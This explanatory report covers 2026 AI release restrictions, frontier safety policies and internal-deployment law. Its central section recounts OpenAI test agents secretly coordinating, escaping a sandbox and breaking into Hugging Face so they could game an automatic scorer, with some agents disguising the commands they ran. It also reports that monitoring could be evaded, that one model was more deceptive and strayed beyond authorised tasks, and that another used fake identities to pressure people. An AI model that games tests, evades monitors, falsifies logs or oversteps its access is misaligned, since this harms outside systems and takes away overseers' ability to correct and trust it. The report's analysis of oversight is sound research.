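While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI began previewing the model with about 20 organisations on 26 June.

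The model came in three sizes, called Sol, Terra and Luna. The strongest, Sol, roughly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of how well models develop attacks, while producing about a third as much text. In tests on the Firefox and Chromium browsers, it found bugs and some components of an attack but did not build a complete attack by itself. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) concludes that the model fell short of the "critical" level of cyber risk in the company's own safety rules. The release restrictions also covered Terra and Luna, although neither was more capable than OpenAI's earlier models.

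OpenAI and the government chose the users together. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent names and officials gave feedback. According to Quartz (2026), Sam Altman described a stronger government role in a memo to staff, writing that the government was approving access customer by customer.

OpenAI used the preview to find out whether its safeguards interfered with legitimate work. If an automatic check detected a possible attack while Sol was writing a reply, the system could pause the reply and have a larger model review the conversation. This could delay or block honest security researchers, whose requests often resemble an attacker's. Outside testers also kept looking for jailbreaks, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer CAISI's questions.

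METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, caught Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. The cheating had little to do with the security concerns behind the preview, and OpenAI still released the models publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

### Gemini 4 Argon

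Google limited Gemini 4 Argon to vetted cybersecurity experts in September. In July, it had at first limited a specialised model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, to governments and trusted partners. Google had not published how it selected them, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026).

Models' cyber skills had again risen sharply. In the results Google DeepMind published for Gemini 4, the top score on ExploitGym, another test of how well models develop attacks, was 54.8 percent, about 12 points above the next best.

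Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* allows organisations to use Gemini for cybersecurity tasks, such as analysing malicious software or simulating an authorised attack, but only for defence or academic research. Only an organisation's internal security team may use it, each person must log in individually, and the organisation must track what its employees do. These rules address the kind of weakness that let outsiders gain access to Mythos Preview.

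It is unclear how long the limit on Argon lasted, whether the government influenced Google's choice of users, or what Google learned before widening access. Argon is therefore weaker evidence than the other two cases about what a restricted release achieves.

### One model sold in two forms

On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.2 for approved organisations, keeping the division it had introduced in June. Both use the same underlying model but have different safeguards.

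The most important of these are classifiers, smaller AI systems that examine requests and replies and block those that seem dangerous. A classifier can err by letting an attack through or by stopping harmless work. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so a jailbreak that got slightly past them would usually expose only harmless material. Under the June arrangement, Fable notified users when it had blocked a request and passed it to a weaker model.

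Organisations that need the blocked abilities can apply for Mythos. Since October, Anthropic's verification programme for security teams has had three levels of access, and teams apply for the one that suits their work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a starting price of $8 per million tokens sent to the model and $40 per million produced, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost in April. Anthropic also limits the model because of its ability in biology.

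A staged rollout eventually gives everyone the same product, but with Fable and Mythos, some of the model's abilities may never reach the public and would stay limited to vetted users. The developer also has to run the model itself, because anyone who had the weights could run it without the classifiers.

Releasing the public version created a risk because only its safeguards keep ordinary users from most of the abilities that Anthropic considers too dangerous to sell openly. Anthropic expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that defeats the safeguards for a wide range of attacks, although nobody had found one for Fable 5 by the end of June. The company can change the classifiers for every user at once, as it did that month, but it first has to learn about the jailbreak.

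### Did defenders gain enough time?

The best evidence that restriction helps is the number of flaws defenders found before attackers had a comparable model. Mozilla's 271 repairs, for example, protected people who had never heard of Mythos, although nobody can count the attacks the repairs prevented.

The evidence from open-source software is much less encouraging. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws that Mythos Preview and its other models have found there. On 2 November it stood as follows:

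| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Found by a model | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, including 3,225 without outside review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired by maintainers | 629 |

Nearly seven months after Glasswing began, maintainers had repaired about 12 percent of the flaws reported to them. The true figure may be higher, because they sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. But a published repair protects only those who install it. The models had also found more than 30,000 possible flaws that maintainers had not yet heard about.

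Delayed reporting also gives attackers more time to find the same flaws. The security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's records earlier, when maintainers had received less than a tenth of the findings, and identified 18 flaws that maintainers had repaired before Anthropic told them. Other people were evidently finding some of the same flaws as Anthropic.

Competitors also caught up sooner than Anthropic had predicted. Eighty days after Glasswing began, GPT-5.6 matched Mythos Preview on one test of developing attacks, and GLM-5.3's weights came out within five months. Large companies with their own engineers probably finished many of their repairs before then, but most volunteer projects did not.

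A longer restriction would have helped those projects only if they had more people to check and repair code. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations in April. In August it offered $35 million in credits for using Claude, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Credits help if a model can write reliable repairs, but a maintainer still has to decide whether to accept each repair.

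### Who gets access

Restricting a model gives considerable power to whoever selects its users. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that security companies used to compete mainly on skilled staff, data and equipment, and now also depend on access to the best models. A company outside the programme could lose customers to one inside it, however good its work is.

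The first Glasswing partners were mostly large American technology companies, including Amazon and Google, which are also investors in Anthropic. The June expansion brought in more countries and more essential services, but the total was only about 200 organisations. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, so the programme reached at most about one in a thousand of them.

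These figures show unequal access, but not that Anthropic chose partners to protect its business. Google and Microsoft, which compete with it in AI, were among the first to get the model. Starting with large companies also makes sense because one repair to a widely used operating system protects everyone who installs the repair. Rejected applicants cannot easily tell whether a decision was fair when the selection criteria are unpublished, as Google's were in July.

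The Stanford proposal for a neutral board to choose early users would address part of this problem. Anthropic suggested something similar in April, writing that an independent body including companies and public agencies might eventually be the best home for such projects. But Anthropic has continued to run its own verification programme.

Governments gained power as well. The order against Fable 5 cut off all foreign users, regardless of what they used the model for. A hospital in another country that relied on an American model to protect its network could have lost that protection overnight. American users also lost access, though the order did not apply to them.

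### A voluntary review or an informal licence

Critics argue that the United States has in effect begun to license AI models without passing a law. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the government was turning existing powers into a "backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said the system was informal and had no consistent rules. A company that officials treat unfairly would have no published standard to cite and nowhere to appeal.

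The administration rejects this description. After the press reported that OpenAI had received a "green light" for GPT-5.6, a White House official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing of releases was entirely up to the companies. OpenAI also described its preview as a response to a request. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote publicly that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

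The critics have a strong case about Fable 5, since Anthropic could not lawfully restore access for foreign users until the government agreed. But the government's power to block access came from export controls, not the voluntary review. The GPT-5.6 case is less clear. OpenAI was legally free to refuse the request, and there is no public evidence that anyone threatened it. But the request came about two weeks after the government forced a competitor's best models offline, so OpenAI had good reason to expect trouble if it refused. OpenAI wrote that it was cooperating because this seemed the surest way to a broad release within weeks.

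A voluntary system can work under clear rules, as it did when companies chose to follow NIH's published guidelines on recombinant DNA. A licence with published conditions, like California's permits for driverless cars, would formally restrict AI developers more than the 2026 arrangement does, but developers could plan for the conditions and challenge a refusal.

Anthropic and OpenAI draw different conclusions from their experience. Anthropic wants a law that lets the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process based on technical evidence and applied equally to all leading developers. OpenAI opposes making government control of access the long-term default because such control keeps the best tools from defenders and other users, but the company has agreed to help design a repeatable process. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government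 Access* (2026) suggests that the voluntary framework could become the basis for stronger federal oversight.

Even if the 30-day review were compulsory, it would come late in a model's development. It gives officials access shortly before a wider release, when the developer's staff and software agents may already have been using the model for months.

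## OpenAI's unreleased models and the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, software agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. A few staff used it, and nobody outside the company had access. A review held shortly before release, such as the voluntary federal one, would never have covered it.

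### What the agents did

The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards because it would learn little about the abilities of a model that refused to attack anything. It ran the agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no direct internet connection. The research model was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and work in groups. Some of the other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol itself, which the company released to the public that week.

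Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the fullest outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had worked out how to leave each other messages. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

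The agents apparently broke in to cheat on the test. Many of them had tasks that were probably impossible. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI noted that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks mentioned in the agents' messages. OpenAI (2026) had at first said that the agents broke in to get the solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most did so to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make it pass them on tasks they had not solved. Agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but over 90 percent of those active on the message board at its height quickly joined in.

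OpenAI traced some of this behaviour to training, where automatic graders had rewarded similar cheating. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it. The agent got access to the original, copied it and received full credit, which made later cheating more likely.

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator access to part of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private data and used other people's accounts on four outside services. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers. Hugging Face's security staff detected and stopped the intrusion before they knew where it came from.

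### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier. Its technical report gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left messages for one another during training and got onto the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of this around 26 May |
| 27 June | Set off a security alert during a cyber evaluation | Staff on call traced the alert to the evaluation and advised that it need not stop |
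| 4 to 7 July | Overloaded an internal service they had taken control of | Staff rebuilt the service, blocked the known routes and resumed evaluations |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again by a new route | Nobody noticed |
| 11 to 13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Nobody noticed |
| 16 to 17 July | | After Hugging Face announced a break-in, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
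| 19 to 21 July | Attacked OpenAI's own research computers, which set off another alert | Staff stopped the evaluation, connected the two incidents and made them public |

In early July, the people in charge of incident response did not know that agents were communicating or why that mattered. OpenAI conceded that some of these signals could have led it to act sooner.

OpenAI had tools for reading a model's reasoning and flagging dangerous behaviour, but it was not using them on this model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in, but it made that estimate already knowing what to look for. An alert also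 helps only if someone acts on it, and in June the staff on call had let the evaluation continue.

Shutting down the model was also slow. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July and stopped all known work with that family of models by 23 July, but staff found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

### Why a review before release came too late

Regulators usually review products before release because a product still in the laboratory harms few outsiders. But an AI system that can act on other people's computers can harm them during a test. The July attack happened while OpenAI was measuring the models' abilities, the kind of work that release reviews depend on. GPT-5.6 had just been through a government-requested preview, but the preview did not contain the copies OpenAI was running internally with fewer safeguards.

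OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its products would have prevented the attack. In tests after the incident, agents attacked surrounding systems less than 1% as often when they had the instructions and software that customers get. If that is right, the company already had much of the protection it needed but used it only for released products.

Removing some of the safeguards made sense, because a filter that blocks hacking would spoil a test of hacking ability. But a monitor that alerts staff when an agent leaves the test environment would not affect the result, so the need for accurate measurement does not explain why there was no such monitor.

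Other developers had similar incidents. A news article reposted by the Office of Rep. Lieu (2026) reports that a Meta model still in development broke into another organisation's system after an outside testing company misconfigured the test. It also reports that, according to Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos model invented online identities to pressure people into accepting malicious changes to an open-source project. Independent testing may make the results more trustworthy, but the testers then need their own secure facilities.

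The 1976 rules on recombinant DNA are a closer precedent than a drug licence or a driving permit, because they applied to experiments and required stronger containment for riskier ones. AI is harder to contain in one respect. Once scientists had shown that a weakened strain of bacteria died outside the laboratory, they could rely on that result for other experiments with it. A sandbox that held one model may fail with the next, because a better model can find flaws that the earlier one missed.

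### How many copies could run without a release

A developer can also run a model in enormous numbers before anyone outside has access. Suppose it trains a model with 10²⁶ arithmetic operations over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Its machines must then perform

10²⁶ / 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.

Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. A model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time therefore needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. At 50 tokens a second, which is far faster than a person can type, one copy needs

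2 × 10¹¹ × 50 = 10¹³ operations a second.

Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 1.2 million copies running at once on the machines that trained the model.

The calculation unrealistically assumes that the machines are as efficient at running the model as at training it, and that they do nothing else. Training keeps chips busy because they process large batches of text together. When a model writes, it produces one token at a time, and the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Long tasks add to the delay because each copy of the model has to keep its earlier work in memory. The developer also needs machines to serve customers and train the next model.

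If the machines ran at a tenth of their training efficiency, the number of copies would fall to about 120,000. Using half the machines for other work would leave 60,000, and monitoring that added 20 percent to the computing each copy needs would reduce that to about 50,000. The figures of a tenth and a half are only illustrative, but the result is still about 40 times the number of agents on the July message board.

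OpenAI has already assigned 10,000 agents to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's safety policy.

Unlike penicillin's developers, an AI developer has the equipment for mass production from the start, because training a model requires the same equipment as running many copies of it. The copies share the same faults, as Waymo's cars do, so a tendency to cheat on impossible tasks can appear in hundreds of agents at once. In July, the agents also passed their discoveries to one another.

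### What the agents do for OpenAI's researchers

OpenAI's own researchers are among the heaviest users of its models. The company reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) how often its agents completed research tasks without help:

| Task | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Tasks that would take a person two to four hours, March 2026 | 23% |
| Tasks of the same length, October 2026 | 46% |
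| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Writing the code that runs models for users | 25% |

The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. That would come to $600,000 over 250 working days, though OpenAI spends less to run its models than it charges customers.

These rates cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over. If researchers avoid giving agents work that seems hopeless, the rates overstate what the agents could do across all research. They could also understate progress, since people tend to hand over harder tasks as the agents improve. Either way, the agents failed or needed help with more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that reliability limits how much people can delegate.

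The speed of adoption at OpenAI fits their argument less well. Its researchers build the tools, understand their weaknesses and need no outside approval to use them, so they can change how they work faster than a hospital can. In September the company said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" and aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If agents do more of the research that produces the next model, outsiders will have less time to prepare for it.

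### The thresholds of 2025

OpenAI's main safety rules already covered some work before release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with abilities that could cause severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It has two thresholds. For cybersecurity they work as follows:

| Threshold | What the model can do | When safeguards are necessary |
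|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or find and exploit important flaws automatically | Security controls during development, protection against misuse before release, and protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use |
| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack from only a general goal | During development, even if OpenAI has no plan to release the model |

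Misalignment means a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. For a Critical model, the framework also required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, makes recommendations under the framework, which OpenAI's leaders may accept or reject. A safety committee of the board oversees their decisions.

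The July attack exposed two weaknesses in this design. First, OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, so the strictest rules for development did not apply to it, yet agents below the Critical threshold broke into another company. Second, the definition of severe harm focuses on catastrophes. The break-in caused far less than hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it was serious for Hugging Face and showed that OpenAI could not contain its own tests.

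The framework treats AI that speeds up AI research in a similar way. A model reaches the High level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. The specific guidance at that level calls only for security controls. The Critical level would require something like a superhuman research scientist, or several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace. At that level, OpenAI must again stop until it has specified safeguards. Between these levels, agents could take over a large share of the company's research without triggering the strictest rules.

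### The pauses of August and September

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical-level capabilities for Astra, a model then in development. This was the first time the Critical threshold had mattered in practice. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack.

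On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a wider slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI had found the cheating in this stage of training, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. The largest planned run was still on hold.

OpenAI also required monitoring whenever it gave tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during reinforcement learning or evaluations. Small detectors check every token the model produces and pass anything suspicious to larger AI systems to investigate. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the cost of running the models it covers, so a developer under competitive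 pressure has a reason to do less of it.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first Critical model and judged the safeguards good enough for release. It had built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with tempting security systems nearby. Without its product safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into those systems in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but a test modelled on the last incident may miss other kinds of misbehaviour.

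The 2025 framework had left OpenAI to work out its Critical safeguards later. The company specified them in the same weeks it had to apply them, while some work on Astra continued.

Another research model got limited internet access on 20 September. 日本時事新聞 reports that an agent working on a training task bypassed the network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected the activity within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff did not stop the job for two and a half hours. The response was much faster than in July, when 11 days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alert that led OpenAI to act, but it took well over the half hour that the August rules allowed for serious alerts. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers.

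Meanwhile, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, Reuters reported on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. The review before release kept a faulty model from the public, but cancelling a release does not by itself limit what a developer does with a model internally.

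### Safety cases and the three stages

On the day of the Reuters report, OpenAI proposed an earlier check. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a developer should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, like those California now requires for driverless cars. OpenAI called a full safety case an aspiration and admitted that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of ability.

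Unlike a carmaker, which can describe the vehicle it wants to put on the road, an AI developer has to write about a model whose abilities will change during the run. The strongest part of its safety case will therefore probably cover what the model can reach, who is watching it and how quickly they can stop it. The bigger difference is that OpenAI both writes and judges its own safety case, while California's motor vehicle department can reject a company's.

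The company brought these measures together on 18 November in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The policy divides a model's life into three stages, and a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next one:

| Stage | Who uses the model, and where | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers train, test and use it in isolation from the internet | Containment and monitoring |
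| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work, with access to the internet, company messages and source code | The model's alignment, filters for dangerous requests, and monitoring |
| External deployment | People and organisations outside OpenAI use it | Alignment, filters, and investigation of suspicious use afterwards |

The review before internal deployment is the most important addition. OpenAI considers moving a model from isolated research to ordinary staff use a large change in risk, because the model can then affect the systems the company uses to build and run its products. Before that move, staff test how the model responds to restrictions and replay records of earlier programming work to see what it would do. Internal deployment also lets staff find problems in real work before the model is released to the public.

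During research, OpenAI keeps its models contained because it does not yet trust their alignment to prevent harm. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that models in development may not have finished their safety training. The company has its strongest models try to break out of the new environment, and their attempts have uncovered further weaknesses.

A central control system can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A copy writing at the 50 tokens a second assumed earlier would produce another 1,750 tokens in that time. This is fast enough to stop most attacks that unfold over hours, but people took far longer to decide in both June and September. OpenAI is working on tools that would end an evaluation automatically if alerted staff do not respond.

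### What outside assessors could examine

OpenAI let Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt work at its offices for a total of six days. They took no payment from the company and received more than a thousand complete records of agents' work. Their report gave the public a better explanation of the agents' behavior than OpenAI's first announcement had.

But OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the terms. It also set the period under investigation, as Greenblatt (2026) noted in a summary of the same title. The investigators focused on 7 to 13 July and did not examine the earlier warnings in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own computers or the company's plans to fix the problem. Those omissions matter because the agents had begun leaving messages in May, and an outside account of the attack alone cannot establish why nobody intervened.

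Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the records they checked, where agents had disguised which commands they ran. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it saw had altered the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately use. Both statements can be true if OpenAI keeps separate logs, but an investigator would need access to all of them to confirm this.

METR has since asked for independent investigations into root causes, including whether particular training runs encouraged the misbehaviour. It accepts that this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* went further, suggesting that the law should require AI companies to give investigators the kind of access that American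 transport accident investigators have.

A second outside review, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), concentrated on monitoring. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI had in July. They found several ways for an agent to avoid it, and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI's own descriptions of its earlier practice do not quite agree. On 18 August it wrote that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal use and frontier reinforcement learning. Eight days later, it said in its technical report that it had concentrated on internal programming rather than research. The outside finding fits the later description better, and without it the public would have had no good way to choose between the two.

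In November OpenAI began a more regular arrangement with METR and three other organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules for on-site work, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Embedded assessors could see a model months before release, when outsiders most needed access in 2026. But they work there at OpenAI's invitation, which OpenAI can withdraw more easily than it could ignore an inspector.

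### Doubts about self-policing

OpenAI accepted a real setback by slowing its own work, which is evidence against the view that its safety rules are only for show. The board's safety committee has also twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, according to its chair's court testimony, as reported by Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the company's restructuring.

Critics doubt that such restraint will last. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing the release of some models, and OpenAI was also pausing some work, but neither was stopping altogether. Anthropic said its safeguards prevented misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. A company that pauses alone loses time to competitors that continue, so it has an incentive to keep the pause short.

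The internal reviewers also depend on the company they review. In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had split up the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied disbanding it and said the research leaders for each risk all reported to its head of safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) noted that the newspaper had described much the same arrangement. Placing safety staff in research teams may help them notice problems sooner, but it can make them less willing to stop a colleague's project.

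OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks government for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before deployment and support independent assessments, and for rules requiring developers to secure their systems. The security rules would do more to prevent another break-in like July's, because an attack could happen during a pre-deployment evaluation. Some new laws impose duties on developers' internal use of models, but none of the reviews OpenAI introduced in 2026 gives an outside body the power to stop a training run.

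California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). OpenAI's technical report contains evidence that either side could use. It describes a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", including impossible tasks and agents that influenced one another. It also says that staff saw agents communicating and reaching the internet in May, and let an evaluation continue after an alert in June.

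Unlike a release review, a lawsuit of this kind can hold a developer liable for harm at any stage, including a test of a model it never meant to sell. But the case begins only after the damage, and the fear of being sued may discourage companies from publishing reports as detailed as OpenAI's. No-blame investigations, like those Britain allows for automated vehicles, could ease that fear.

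## When legal duties begin in Europe, California and New York

Product safety law usually applies once a company sells a product or puts it into service. That works for a lift, which earns nothing until a customer installs it. But staff can use an AI model for valuable work months before its release, and the Hugging Face break-in showed that an unreleased model can harm outsiders.

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compared four legal texts as they stood in January 2026: the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed US federal law. They found three gaps in how these texts deal with internal deployment:

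- Unclear scope: it is often uncertain whether, or from what point, a company's own use of a model counts.
- Assessment at fixed moments: companies review a model at set times, but can keep changing it in between.
- Missing information: regulators have no independent way to learn which models a company uses internally or what those models can do.

### Two dangers of internal use

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes two ways that internal deployment could go badly wrong. First, a company could lose control if it unknowingly handed its AI research to a "scheming" model, which secretly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. The model could use that position to gain resources and avoid oversight. Second, if AI greatly sped up AI research inside one company, that company could gain enormous power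 before governments noticed, and so undermine democratic institutions.

The attack on Hugging Face is some evidence of the danger of losing control, since some agents disguised the commands they ran. But they were trying to pass a test, not carrying out a long-term plan. The political danger is harder to assess because outsiders see so little. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes charts from Anthropic that include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model was well ahead of Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. The charts show that a developer can have much better models than it sells, but not that it has gained political power from them.

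Stix and colleagues also examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU. In most of them, "deploy" could mean more than a public or commercial release, and some definitions explicitly included internal use. That was encouraging, but where a text isn't explicit, a company can argue for a narrower meaning. California and New York later chose a narrow definition and added separate rules for internal use.

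### The European AI Act

The EU's AI Act has different rules for models and systems. A model is the trained program, while a system is a usable product built around it, such as a chatbot or a coding agent with access to a company's files. The Act applies to a system when a company places it on the market, which means first supplying it commercially in the EU, even for free. It also applies when a company puts a system into service, which includes "own use" in the EU.

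The own-use rule seems to cover internal deployment, but the strictest duties for frontier AI apply to models, and the Act's article on scope mentions only models placed on the market. According to Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, a model counts as being on the market when a company builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper conclude that this would cover most internal models in real use, because companies usually connect them to tools and other software.

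An exception in the same recital weakens this conclusion. The duties for models do not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that this exception covers a research assistant for its own staff, but a regulator could reply that a model writing the code for the next commercial product is essential to that product.

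The Act also has two research exemptions. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, such as a model that researchers make deceptive to study deception. Kwon and Casper argue that using AI to speed up commercial development should not qualify. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. This exemption ends when real use begins, but that moment is hard to identify if the same staff test a model and rely on it on the same day.

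The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must then assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. It must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will, and either can happen before training ends.

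A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how providers can meet these duties. Under the Code, providers should manage risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including development. But each company can define its own risk levels and decide which are acceptable, so a company could treat its offices as a low-risk setting that needs fewer safeguards.

These duties took effect in August 2025. The Act allowed the Commission to enforce them from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes, mainly to delay separate rules for high-risk systems, but these did not move the enforcement date.

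### California and New York

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December but objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the act close to California's law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law.

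The California and New York laws both define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training such a model, and most of the duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

To deploy a model, under both laws, is to make it available to a third party, except when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. Large developers must also publish a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. The two laws differ in several practical respects:

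| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Registration | None | Before a large developer develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, with renewal every two years |
| Summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company specifies | Every three months, or on another schedule the state accepts |
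| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes, for staff who work on critical safety risks | None |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million at first, then $3 million |

The penalty figures come from MoFo's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The Act also gives New York's financial regulator a new office that can write detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

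A company's framework must describe how the company reviews risks before deciding to deploy a frontier model or "use it extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively", which could refer to the number of staff, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results. The summaries sent to the state partly fill this gap, because they cover risks from any internal use, extensive or not. But the company writes those summaries from its own assessments, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it assessed the right uses.

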